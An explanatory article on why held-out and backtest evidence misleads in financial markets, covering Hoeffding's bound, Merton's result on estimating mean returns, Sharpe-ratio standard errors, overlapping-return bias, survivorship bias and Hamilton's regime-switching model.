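# Out-of-sample evidence in financial markets: why held-out tests mislead and what they can establish

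## What a held-out test assumes, and what market returns are like

Out-of-sample evidence is evidence of how a forecasting model or trading rule performs on data that nobody used to build it. In finance, the model may be a regression that predicts next month's stock returns from company accounts, or a neural network that ranks several thousand shares every morning. With enough patience, anyone can make such a model fit past data. To learn whether it will also earn money, researchers and fund managers usually hold out part of the data, fit the model on the rest, and test it on the held-out part.

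Most of machine learning relies on held-out tests and has done well with them, but their record in markets is worse. The explanation starts with the tests' assumptions, which people seldom state because they are roughly true in most applications.

### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a bank wants software to read handwritten digits on cheques and has 70,000 images labelled with the right answers. Its engineers divide the images into three sets. On one of them, the training set, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. "Anything goes on the training set," as *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* puts it, so a good score there proves very little. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the extreme case of a rule that labels each image by copying the label of the most similar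 training image. The rule makes no mistakes on the training set, because every image there is its own closest match, but it usually does make mistakes on new images.

The engineers try several versions of the model and compare them on the validation set. Taken alone, each version's score is an unbiased estimate, but the winner's score tends to be too high because the engineers chose that version partly for its luck on those images. So they keep a third set, the test set, and use it only once, after they have made all their choices.

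A model's score is biased if the same data was used to choose the model, even if that data is called a test set. Seldin imagines a team that tests its model, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead, gets a better score on the same test set and adopts the network. The team has used the test set to choose between models, so the network's score is biased just as a validation score would be. The team needs fresh data or a correction for that choice.

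### Hoeffding's bound

Let each test case produce a loss between 0 and 1, for instance 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Write $R$ for the model's true error, meaning its average loss over all the cases it could ever meet, and $\hat R$ for its average loss on $n$ test cases. If the cases are independent draws from that population, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large gap between the two:

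$$P\left(|\hat R - R| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 for 95% confidence gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is about 0.014 for 10,000 test cases. If a digit reader errs on 3% of 10,000 test images, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true error rate is between 1.6% and 4.4%. With only 100 images, the margin would be 0.14 and the test would be close to useless.

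The formula has no term for the complexity of the model. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee by fixing the classifier before the test data come in. Its errors on those data then behave like flips of a biased coin, however many parameters it has.

Testing many models adds little to the margin of error if the team fixes the whole list in advance. Seldin divides the permitted chance of failure equally among $M$ models, so the margin depends on $M$ only through its logarithm. With 10,000 cases, going from one model to 1,000 widens the two-sided margin from 0.014 to 0.023. The error can be far larger if the team uses earlier test scores to build each new model. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple strategy of this kind can bias the result by as much as $\sqrt{M/n}$ for $M$ models and $n$ cases, or about 0.3 with the same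 numbers.

In practice, the damage from reusing a test set has been much smaller. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants submit models for a shared prediction problem. Contestants could repeatedly check their progress against a public ranking, while a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The paper compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is reassuring about reuse, but it is much weaker evidence that models hold up when the world changes, because both test sets usually come from the same pool of data.

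### Four conditions

The guarantee holds when:

- the test cases come from the distribution that the model will meet in use;
- they are independent of one another, or close to it;
- they played no part in choosing the model;
- using the model does not change the outcomes it predicts.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a similar list of assumptions: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough of them. They treat these as sufficient but note that weaker assumptions sometimes work. For time series, stationarity or ergodicity can replace independence. A series is stationary if the probabilities governing it do not change over time, and ergodic if one long stretch of it shows each pattern about as often as its probability implies. If both hold, the measured error still approaches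 the true error as the test grows longer. But the figure of 0.014 no longer holds, because Hoeffding's proof requires independent cases.

A held-out test assumes that using a prediction does not change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls predictions "performative" when they change the distribution of what they predict. Stock prices are one of its examples, because forecasts drive the trading that moves prices.

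The cheque reader easily meets all four conditions. Next year's handwriting will look like this year's, one customer's sevens don't affect another's, and people don't write differently because a machine is reading.

### Returns, Sharpe ratios and backtests

The return on an investment is its change in price plus any cash it paid out, divided by the starting price. A share that starts the year at 100, pays a dividend of 2 and ends at 118 has returned 20%. Suppose it returns 8% in the second year and −4% in the third, while Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government and the standard safe asset, pay 2% every year. The share's excess return is its return minus that of the safe asset, which gives 18%, 6% and −6% for the three years. Vansteenberghe (2026) writes in *Quantitative methods in finance* that excess returns are almost always the object of interest, because asset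 pricing is about compensation for risk.

The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary around their average. Here the average is 6% and the standard deviation is 12%, so the Sharpe ratio is 0.5 per year. The period has to be stated because the average grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation of uncorrelated returns grows only with the square root of time. A Sharpe ratio of 0.05 per day is therefore about 0.8 per year.

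A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past data. For example, on the figures above, the rule "hold the share if it beat Treasury bills last year, otherwise hold bills" would have held the share in the second and third years, earning excess returns of 6% and −6%, which average zero. If the share's excess returns scatter by 12 percentage points in this decade and by 30 in the next, the series is not stationary. Each decade is then a regime, a period in which returns and their relation to predictors behave in a roughly constant way.

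### What market returns are like

Vansteenberghe writes the next return as

$$r_{t+1} = \mu_t + \sigma_t z_{t+1}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the part that someone with today's information could forecast, $\sigma_t$ is the current volatility, and $z_{t+1}$ is a surprise with mean zero and variance one. For daily returns on a stock index, $\mu_t$ is around 0.05% and $\sigma_t$ around 1%, a ratio of one to twenty. Much of that 0.05% is the reward for owning shares, which an investor can collect without forecasting anything.

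Suppose that $\mu_t$ varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and that a model predicts its value exactly every morning. The model's squared errors would be only about 0.25% lower than those of a constant forecast, and no model could do better. Forecasters call this percentage reduction the out-of-sample R². By contrast, Freiesleben and Zezulka report that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

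Past returns are poor predictors of future ones. *Stylized Facts and Simulating Long Range Financial Data* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.0577 between the sign of one return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the sign of the next. The correlation is statistically significant, but the two signs agree only about 53 times in 100.

However, large price moves tend to follow large moves in either direction, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days, a pattern known as volatility clustering. For this reason, *Econophysics* (2009) warns against mistaking uncorrelated returns for independent ones.

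*Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues, 2023) tests whether such regularities survive in markets where computers do most of the trading. It examines eleven "stylised facts" that Rama Cont listed in 2001 as common to many assets and periods. The study used all reported trades in the thirty Dow Jones Industrial Average stocks over 103 trading days in 2018 and 2019, and compared the results with artificial series of pure noise. Eight of the eleven facts still held. Correlations between one-minute returns were hard to tell from noise beyond a lag of about eight minutes, but correlations between the absolute sizes of those returns lasted more than a hundred minutes in most of the stocks.

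One of the three facts that failed was the leverage effect, the tendency for volatility to rise after losses. Vansteenberghe still lists it as a standard feature of returns. Five months of intraday trading data from thirty large companies cannot show whether the effect holds for daily returns over decades.

Extreme returns are also far more common than a bell curve predicts. Cont put the tail index of most return series between two and five. With an index of three, moves beyond five standard deviations are eight times as frequent as moves beyond ten. Under a bell curve, they would be more than ten thousand trillion times as frequent.

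These heavy tails matter for testing because Hoeffding's bound requires losses between 0 and 1. Scoring calls on the market's direction as right or wrong meets that requirement, but measuring profits in money does not, and a few extreme days can dominate the average profit. Vansteenberghe drew 200 samples of 100,000 independent values from a distribution with a tail index of three. Even excluding the most extreme tenth of the samples, the measured variance ranged from 13% below the true value to 15% above it. With a tail index of six, the range was 3% below to 4% above.

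Assets also move together. Standard pricing models, as Vansteenberghe presents them, explain average excess returns by exposure to a few common factors, such as the overall market. So a test on 500 shares in a single month provides far less evidence than 500 independent tests. If every pair of shares had a correlation of 0.3, the average of their 500 returns would be about as noisy as the average of three independent returns.

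Finally, there is only one history. An engineer who doubts the cheque reader can collect another 10,000 cheques, but nobody can collect another 2008.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) concludes that standard validation methods, which assume roughly independent and identically distributed data, can fail on financial series. Each of the four conditions may not hold. Economies, regulations and rival investors change, so the returns a model faces in use may follow a different distribution from those in its test. Because of shared shocks and clustered volatility, thousands of returns carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent observations, called the effective sample size. Researchers have searched the same few decades of prices so often that little of that data is still unseen, and picking the best of many noisy results overstates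 the true performance, an error called selection bias. Orders also move prices, so a model that trades on its forecasts changes the returns it was forecasting.

### Pseudo-out-of-sample tests and live records

Suppose a researcher in 2026 fits a model on returns up to 2014 and tests it on returns from 2015 to 2025. The fitting algorithm never used the test years, but the researcher lived through them and knows that large American technology companies did well and that the crash of March 2020 reversed within months. This knowledge can shape the choice of market, predictors and method even when the researcher is trying to be fair. The test is pseudo-out-of-sample because the data, though withheld from fitting, already existed when the researcher designed the method. Every backtest on withheld history is pseudo-out-of-sample, including walk-forward backtests, which repeatedly train on the past,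 test on the period that follows and move forward.

Such tests are also open to leakage, where the model receives information it would not have had at the time of the decision. Nikolopoulos gives the example of scaling a predictor with statistics from the whole sample, including future data.

A live record starts when the owner of a trading rule has fixed the rule and begins trading with it. Because the outcomes do not exist yet, nobody can use them to choose the rule, and no future data can leak into it. The trades also incur real costs, and the orders move the prices at which they are filled. Paper trading, which means following a fixed rule forward in time without placing orders, also gives new outcomes but does not show how the orders would move prices.

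Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that historical data alone cannot supply that reaction. Let the next return be

$$Y = \mu(H) + \beta A + \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the history so far, $A$ is the trade that the model makes, $\beta$ is the effect of the trade on the return, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. In the historical data the model was not trading, so $A$ is zero and every value of $\beta$ fits equally well. Now take a model that forecasts $\mu(H)$ perfectly and trades in proportion, with $A = \mu(H)$. On history its mean squared error is $\sigma^2$, the lowest possible. Once it trades, the error is $\sigma^2 + \beta^2 E[\mu(H)^2]$, and more history of the same kind will not reveal how large the second term is. A firm can estimate $\beta$ by varying its orders at random, but that is an experiment in the market and no longer a backtest.

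This hardly matters for a small investor in a busy market, but it can be a problem for large or popular strategies. Schmitt also shows that the gap between a model's error on historical data and its error in use is limited by the size of its trades multiplied by the market's sensitivity to them. One of Schmitt's examples compares an accurate forecaster with a timid one whose forecasts are a quarter as large. The accurate forecaster has the smaller error on historical data, and also in use until enough money follows the forecasts. The resulting demand then pushes returns so far from what it predicted that the timid forecaster has the smaller error. Schmitt chose the numbers for illustration, so they don't establish a threshold for any actual market.

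Live records are short. A rule that went live in January 2024 has less than three years of results by December 2026, while a researcher can backtest the same rule on fifty years of data in an afternoon.

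## How little a price history says about average returns

A fifty-year backtest contains about 12,600 daily returns, but they give no more precise an estimate of an asset's or trading rule's average return than the fifty yearly returns they add up to. The economist Robert Merton derived this result in 1980, and it applies equally to a share index, a fund and a learned trading model.

### Merton's result

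Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, worked with logarithmic returns. The logarithmic return over a period is the logarithm of the final value divided by the starting value, so the returns of successive periods simply add up. Suppose we watch a market for $T$ years and record its return $n$ times, at intervals of $\Delta = T/n$ years. If the yearly mean $\mu$ and the yearly volatility $\sigma$ stay constant, each recorded return is

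$$x_k = \mu\Delta + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta}\,\varepsilon_k$$

where the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. The natural estimate of $\mu$ is the sum of the returns divided by the number of years:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{n\,\sigma^2\Delta}{T^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}$$

The standard error of the mean yearly return is $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ whether we record prices every year or every second, because the logarithmic returns sum to the logarithm of the ratio of the last price to the first, and every price in between cancels.

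At an annual volatility of 16%, roughly that of a broad share index, the standard error of the average annual return is 3.2 percentage points after 25 years and 1.6 points after 100. Reducing it to one point would take 256 years. If shares beat Treasury bills by an average of 6 points a year over 25 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from slightly below zero to more than 12 points.

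Volatility is much easier to estimate than the mean. Merton averages the squared returns, and the variance of that estimate is about $2\sigma^4/n$, where $n$ is the number of observations, so more frequent observations do help. He calculates that yearly data give a standard error about nineteen times as large as daily data from the same years. With 16% volatility and normally distributed returns, one year of daily data gives a standard error of about 0.7 points for the volatility and 16 points for the mean.

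Heavy tails make volatility harder to estimate than this, and volatility also changes over time. Merton argued that because volatility changes, the contrast between estimating it and estimating the mean matters in practice. A few months of daily prices give a usable estimate of current volatility, while an estimate of the mean from the same prices has "so much error as to be almost useless". For the same reason, forecasts of risk are easier to test than forecasts of return. Sampling more often eventually stops helping even for volatility, because a recorded closing price may come from a trade an hour earlier, and that delay is a larger share of a shorter interval (0.6% of a week, but a sixth of a six-hour trading day).

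Merton's own estimates show how weak the evidence about the mean is. They cover the New York Stock Exchange from July 1926 to June 1978, when the volatility of monthly excess returns was equivalent to 20.4% a year. By the formula above, 52 years at that volatility give the mean annual excess return a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. Merton fitted three models of the expected excess return. It averaged 8.3% a year in the model that made it proportional to the market's variance, 12.0% in the one that made it proportional to the market's standard deviation, and 10.4% in the one that held it constant. Merton thought it unlikely that the data could reject any of the three.

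Small changes in the sample period had large effects on the estimates. Dropping the first three years of a 1962–1978 sample cut the constant model's estimate by 44%. The same model's estimate was −1.5% a month for 1938–1942 and +2.2% a month for 1942–1946.

Merton addressed this by adding information from outside the price history. Investors who dislike risk will not hold shares unless they expect to earn more than the safe rate, so he required the expected excess return to be positive. This requirement made almost no difference to the estimate over 52 years. In the 1938–1942 window, it raised the estimate from −1.5% a month to +0.3%, so that estimate came mostly from the assumption.

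### How long it takes to detect a Sharpe ratio

Investors usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is an estimate too. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived its sampling distribution. With $n$ independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}SR^2}{n}}$$

where $SR$ is the Sharpe ratio for one period, such as a day. The 1 comes from the error in the mean and the other term from the error in the volatility. A daily Sharpe ratio is so small that the second term hardly matters. Converted to yearly units, the standard error is then close to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a record of $T$ years, which is Merton's $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ divided by $\sigma$.

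*Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* applies this formula to the US stock market from 2011 to 2020. The 95% interval for the yearly Sharpe ratio runs from 0.37 to 1.64, so ten years of daily prices are too few to distinguish a mediocre investment from an outstanding one.

The same standard error determines how long a test must run. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects a true Sharpe ratio of zero when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true ratio has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. So the ratio must be at least $2.8/\sqrt{T}$, and the number of years needed is

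$$T \approx \frac{7.84}{SR^2}$$

with $SR$ now the yearly ratio.

| True yearly Sharpe ratio | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 31 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 |

These figures assume a single strategy chosen before seeing the test data. A strategy chosen as the best of many backtests needs stronger evidence. The figures also apply only to whether a strategy earns more than the safe rate. To test whether it beats holding the market, we would apply the formula to the difference between the two returns, which often has a small Sharpe ratio.

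Many performance reports give a Sharpe ratio without its statistical significance. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this first among five recurring errors.

The simple formula can also be too optimistic. Lo warns against the common practice of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by $\sqrt{12}$ to get a yearly one, because the result is wrong when returns are correlated over time. If returns in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.2, and the correlation is multiplied by 0.2 with each further month, this method overstates the yearly ratio by about 20%.

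Lopsided returns are a bigger problem. A fund that sells insurance against crashes collects small gains in most months and occasionally takes a very large loss. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* also gives a version of the standard error for such cases:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - SR\,\gamma_1 + \tfrac{1}{4}(\gamma_2 + 2)\,SR^2}{n}}$$

Here $\gamma_1$ is the skewness, which is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and $\gamma_2$ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a bell curve. For a fund with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2, measured from monthly returns, with $\gamma_1 = -3$ and $\gamma_2 = 15$, the standard error of the Sharpe ratio is nearly twice what the simple formula gives. The fund therefore needs a record more than three times as long for the same precision. If the large loss has not happened yet, the measured skewness won't reflect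 the risk of it, and the correction will be too small. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to returns whose volatility clusters.

### Fast and slow strategies

We learn nothing more about a strategy's mean return by recording its returns more often, but we do learn more if the strategy makes more independent bets, because that raises its yearly Sharpe ratio.

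Suppose each bet earns on average 5% of its own standard deviation. With 100 independent bets of equal size a year, the yearly Sharpe ratio is $0.05 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.5$, and the test takes 31 years. With 400 bets a year, the ratio is 1 and the test takes eight years. With 3,600 bets a year, the ratio is 3 and the test takes between ten and eleven months. The test requires about 3,100 bets in every case, and the strategies differ only in how long they take to place them.

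A firm can collect that many bets by trading every few minutes, or by betting on hundreds of shares at once, provided the outcomes are close to independent. Frequent trading adds costs, and if these take half of the 5% edge, the number of bets needed quadruples to about 12,500.

A slow allocation rule makes too few decisions to pass the same test. Suppose a rule moves savings from shares to bonds when shares look expensive, and changes its position once every five years. It makes only ten decisions in fifty years. To pass, it would need an average return per decision of almost 90% of the standard deviation, nearly eighteen times the edge in the example above. The rule may still be good, but a backtest can hardly show it. Nearly every saver has to make infrequent decisions like these. Merton pointed out that even a purely passive investor needs an estimate of the market's expected return to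 decide how much to put in shares.

### Overlapping returns

Researchers who study slow strategies often use overlapping periods to get more observations. Sixty years of monthly data contain 661 five-year returns if a new five-year window starts every month. But neighbouring windows share 59 of their 60 months, and only 12 windows can fit in the sample without overlapping.

Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, examined how this affects a famous finding. Economists had regressed stock returns on slow-moving predictors such as the dividend yield (dividends divided by price). The predictors explained very little of the next month's return but much more of the return over several years. In one textbook example, the R² was never above 2% at one month but was 14% at two years and 26% at four. Many economists concluded that returns are predictable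 over long horizons.

The paper shows that the same pattern appears even when returns are unpredictable. A dividend yield changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.953 from one year to the next. Suppose one month happens to bring an unusually high return while the yield is high. A regression on monthly returns counts that month once, but a regression on five-year returns includes it in sixty overlapping windows, most of which began when the yield was high. The effect of this coincidence therefore grows with the horizon. Even with no predictability, the one-year and five-year estimates have a correlation of about 94%, so the five-year estimate largely repeats the one-year estimate.

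In simulations without predictability, the five-year coefficient averaged 4.3 times the one-year coefficient. In actual US data for 1926–2004 the ratio was 4.0, well within the range expected by chance. When Boudoukh and colleagues tested all the horizons together, none of the standard predictors was significant at the 10% level in the simulated distribution. Two newer predictors were significant, a measure of total payouts to shareholders and the share of new financing that companies raise by issuing stock. Some predictability is therefore still possible, though much less than one would infer from the rising R².

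The overlapping windows add a little information. By the paper's variance formula, with a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield, the 661 five-year returns contain about as much information as 13 non-overlapping ones, instead of 12. But Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, found a larger bias in overlapping regressions than in non-overlapping ones.

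Some researchers study 30-year returns by drawing months at random from the historical record and stringing them together into thousands of artificial 30-year histories. *Long-Run Stock Return Distributions* (Dzemski, Farago and colleagues, 2025) proved that this does not overcome the shortage of data. A record of 120 years has 1,440 months but only four separate 30-year returns. Any error in the estimated monthly mean is repeated 360 times in a 30-year return, which cancels the apparent gain from having so many months.

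To measure the error, they simulated 120-year histories with a monthly volatility of 6%. They used each history to estimate the 10th percentile of 30-year returns, the return that only one investor in ten falls below. The true value was a gain of 7%, but nine in ten estimates fell between a loss of 60% and a gain of 170%. Daily, monthly and yearly data gave virtually the same precision, as we would expect from Merton's result.

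### Assets that move together

How much a test gains from adding more assets depends on how closely they move together. Take $n$ assets with the same volatility, where every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average return is $\sigma^2\,(1 + (n-1)\rho)/n$. Comparing this with $\sigma^2/n$, the variance for independent assets, gives the effective number of assets:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

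The formula gives an effective number of 3.3 for the earlier example of 500 shares with a correlation of 0.3. Five years of monthly returns on those shares fill 30,000 rows but carry about as much information on the average return as 200 independent observations. Adding another 5,000 shares would barely change that, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

Dzemski and colleagues derive the same formula for national stock markets that share a global factor, with $\rho$ replaced by the share of each market's variance that the factor explains. That share is about 0.4 in their data on 21 countries from 1900 to 2020. The data set has more than 2,500 yearly returns, but they estimate a common mean only as precisely as about 285 years of returns from a single market would, or fewer than ten separate 30-year periods.

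The formula is less discouraging for a strategy that buys some shares and sells others short (borrows and sells them to profit if they fall). If the two sides react equally to the market, its movements cancel, and the count depends on the correlation between the parts of the returns that remain. With a remaining correlation of 0.01, the 500 shares count as about 83, which is why strategies spread across many shares are easier to test. But the count is sensitive to small changes in this correlation, and at 0.05 it would fall to 19.

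### Recessions and crashes

For some questions, the sample size is the number of events, not the number of days or shares. Suppose a fund builds a model to get out of the stock market before recessions and tests it on fifty years of daily data. The data cover 12,600 days but only eight recessions, so the test has eight observations. The model gets out in time for six of the recessions. Someone tossing a coin before each one would do at least as well 14% of the time.

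Crashes are rarer still, and a country's own history may contain very few. van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), in *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, define a crash as a year in which the stock market returns less than −30%, and they use the experience of 55 countries since 1920 to estimate the risk in each. In the simplest version of their method, the estimated yearly probability of a crash is

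$$\frac{\text{crashes observed} + \alpha}{\text{years observed} + \alpha + \beta}$$

The model estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from all the countries together. They act like extra years of data, $\alpha$ with a crash and $\beta$ without. If the other countries' experience were worth 20 years of data, two of them with a crash, a country with two crashes in a century would have an estimated risk of 3.3% a year instead of 2%. A country with 23 years of history and no crash would have one of 4.7% instead of zero.

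This only works if the countries are similar enough for one to be evidence about another. Crashes also tend to hit many countries at once, so a worldwide crash in thirty markets is closer to one episode than to thirty. The paper accounts for these simultaneous crashes by adding a shared high-risk state, in which a crash becomes more likely everywhere.

### Markets that survived

The errors discussed so far are random, and a longer history would shrink them. Choosing which market to study adds a bias that a longer history of the same market does not remove.

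Suppose that every stock market in the world earns 8% in a normal year but has a 1% chance each year of losing everything to war, revolution or expropriation. The expected return is then 6.9% a year. About 37 in 100 such markets would survive a century, and a researcher who studied one of the survivors would measure an average return of 8%. The extra 1.1 percentage points are the reward for a risk that did not materialise in that market.

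Most of what economists know about long-run stock returns comes from the United States, which avoided such disasters. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share price indexes for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. From 1921 to 1996, US share prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, the fastest of all, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. These figures leave out dividends, which made up a large part of returns in the early decades, and the data needed a good deal of reconstruction. *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version of the paper, gives 4.73% for the United States and a median of 1.5% elsewhere.

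In *Stocks for the Long Run?*, Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021) collected about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including the periods of war, hyperinflation and exchange closure that other data sets often omit. To avoid picking winners in hindsight, they classified countries as developed using only measures that people could plausibly have had at the time. They then resampled these returns to simulate 30-year investments. The chance of losing money after inflation was 12.1%, compared with 1.2% using US data alone.

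Japan's stock market was the world's largest at the end of 1989, and it lost 21% after inflation over the next thirty years. Estimated from US data alone, the chance of a result that bad was 0.5%.

Dzemski and colleagues agree that the estimates differ but question how much we can conclude from them. They put the 5th percentile of 30-year real returns at −55% for the world and +14% for the United States, but the 90% confidence intervals run from −80% to −3% for the world and from −57% to +204% for the United States. The difference is significant at the 5th percentile (p = 0.03) but not at the median. Once they correct for having compared 21 countries, the difference at the 5th percentile is no longer significant either.

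We need that correction if we noticed the United States because it did so well, but the uncorrected test is fair if we had a reason to single it out before seeing its returns. Dzemski and colleagues add that such corrections are conservative, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the markets are alike.

US shares have beaten safe investments by about 6 percentage points a year over the past century. Van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter attribute about 2 of those points to a bias from luck and learning. Investors were lucky that fewer crashes happened than they had reason to fear. They also gradually learned to see crashes as less likely and paid higher prices for shares, which raised returns along the way but cannot go on indefinitely. The published version, *Is the United States a Lucky Survivor?* (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025), also puts the bias at about one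 third of the measured premium. In America's favour, the 2020 version also finds that the country's average return does not look exceptional given its exposure to the world market.

A bias of 2 points is about as large as the standard error that remains after a century of data. It also distorts backtests of trading rules. The American market eventually recovered from every crash of the last hundred years, so buying after large falls looks safer in an American backtest than it would have been in Tokyo in 1990. Holding out part of the American record does not fix this, because no part of it contains a market that was still down after thirty years.

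## How changing markets weaken the link between past and future

The standard errors in the previous section assume that a market's average return and volatility stay fixed. But a test that needs thirty or eighty years of data will span new regulations, new technologies and new kinds of trader, so its oldest data may describe a market that no longer exists. Including that data makes an estimate less noisy but can bias it as a measure of the current market.

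### Kinds of change

Changes in volatility are the easiest to see and to correct. Suppose a rule trades for five years at an annual volatility of 12% and for another five at 30%. The volatile years account for 86% of the variance of its profits, so the result of the ten-year test depends mostly on those five years. A few months of daily prices give a usable estimate of current volatility, so a researcher can remove most of the problem by dividing each return by the volatility of the preceding months.

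A break in the relation between a predictor and returns is much harder to see. Suppose cheap shares beat expensive ones by 3 percentage points a year for decades, with a volatility of 10 points, and then the advantage falls to zero. The returns after the break look almost the same as those before it. The original advantage has a Sharpe ratio of 0.3, so by the formula for detecting a Sharpe ratio, we would need about 87 years of new data to notice the difference reliably.

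A model can also fail when the relation between predictors and returns has not changed. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, distinguish breaks in that relation from "covariate shift", a change in the values the predictors take. For example, a model trained while interest rates were between 3% and 8% has to extrapolate when rates fall to zero. The more predictors a model uses, the more often new data will combine their values in ways that were rare in the training data.

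Markets may also alternate between regimes, such as calm and crisis. If the probabilities of switching stay fixed, the series as a whole can still be stationary, and a long enough history will contain each regime in its proper proportion. In practice, the available history may contain only a few instances of some regimes. The United States, for example, had only six recessions between 1980 and 2020. If a regime change is permanent, the history contains just one example of it.

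### How trading on a pattern removes it

Traders cause some of the change. Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain kind of share, now priced at 100, is worth 110 a year later on average, although investors would hold it for a return of 5%. People who learn of this buy the share until its price reaches about 104.8. At that price the expected return is 5%, so the pattern disappears.

Existing shareholders gain 4.8% in the process. A backtest run at that moment shows years of 10% returns followed by a jump, so the pattern looks best just as it stops paying.

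Buying usually stops a little before the edge disappears, because trading costs money. Let $m$ be the yearly edge before anyone trades on the pattern, $b$ the amount by which each additional billion dollars reduces it, $c$ the yearly cost of trading, and $K$ the amount invested, in billions of dollars. Money flows in until $m - bK = c$, so $K = (m-c)/b$. If the edge starts at 4%, trading costs 1%, and each billion reduces the edge by half a percentage point, the pattern attracts 6 billion dollars. The remaining 1% edge still appears in the data, but it only covers the cost of trading.

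This effect comes from other people's orders, so it reaches even people who never trade, and it hurts a small investor as much as a large one. In the earlier example from *Algometrics*, a model's own orders moved the returns it was forecasting, so a small investor could ignore the problem. The patterns most at risk are large, cheap to trade and easy to find, and these also look best in a backtest. Returns to known predictors tend to fall after publication, though studies differ on how much of the fall is due to traders.

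### A model with hidden regimes

The standard model of recurring regimes comes from Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, who applied it to American output. Its parameters depend on a hidden state that follows a Markov chain, which means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Hamilton (2016), in *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts*, explains a simple version with two states, expansion ($s_t = 1$) and recession ($s_t = 2$). Growth in quarter $t$ is

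$$y_t = m_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average growth rates in the two states and $\varepsilon_t$ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. An expansion continues into the next quarter with probability $p_{11}$, and a recession with probability $p_{22}$.

The model, fitted to American GDP from 1947 to 2004, gives average growth of 4.62% a year in expansions and −0.48% in recessions, with noise of 3.34 points. An expansion has a 0.92 probability of continuing into the next quarter and a recession has a 0.74 probability, so the average expansion lasts 12.5 quarters and the average recession just under four.

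Nobody observes the state, so the analyst has to infer it from growth. A series of $T$ quarters has $2^T$ possible histories of expansion and recession, as *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* points out, but the calculation needs only one step per quarter. The analyst takes last quarter's probabilities and applies the chances of switching to get a prediction for this quarter. When the growth figure arrives, Bayes' rule updates the prediction:

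$$P(s_t = j \mid y_1,\dots,y_t) = \frac{P(s_t = j \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\, f(y_t \mid s_t = j)}{\sum_i P(s_t = i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\, f(y_t \mid s_t = i)}$$

Here $f$ is the bell curve for growth in the given state. If we are certain that last quarter was an expansion, the predicted probability of a recession this quarter is 8%. If output then shrinks at a yearly rate of 1%, which is about four times as likely in a recession as in an expansion, the probability rises to 26%.

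If output shrinks by the same amount in the second quarter, the probability that the first quarter was already a recession rises to 48%, and a third such quarter raises it to 62%. If output instead grows by 5% in the second quarter, the probability falls to 15%. Because regimes last, later quarters are evidence about earlier ones, which makes a regime easier to identify afterwards. An investor who had to decide in the first quarter had only the 26% estimate. A backtest that uses the revised probabilities, or parameters fitted to the whole sample, gives the model information from the future.

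The method has a good record of identifying recessions in real time. Hamilton waits one extra quarter before judging each quarter and uses only the GDP figures available by then. The resulting index, published since 2005 without later revision, has closely tracked the official recession dates. But each value appears about four months after the quarter ends, so the value for a recession's first quarter arrives about seven months after the recession began, when the average recession is more than half over.

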